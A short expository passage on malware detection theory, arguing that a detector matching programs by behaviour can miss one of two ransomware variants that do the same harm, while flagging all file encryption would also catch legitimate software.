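Programs can also do the same harm without behaving identically. A detector that gives the same verdict to all programs with the same behaviour could still miss one of the two ransomware versions in Rullo's example. Requiring the same verdict for every program that encrypts a user's files would cover both versions, but it would also include legitimate encryption software.
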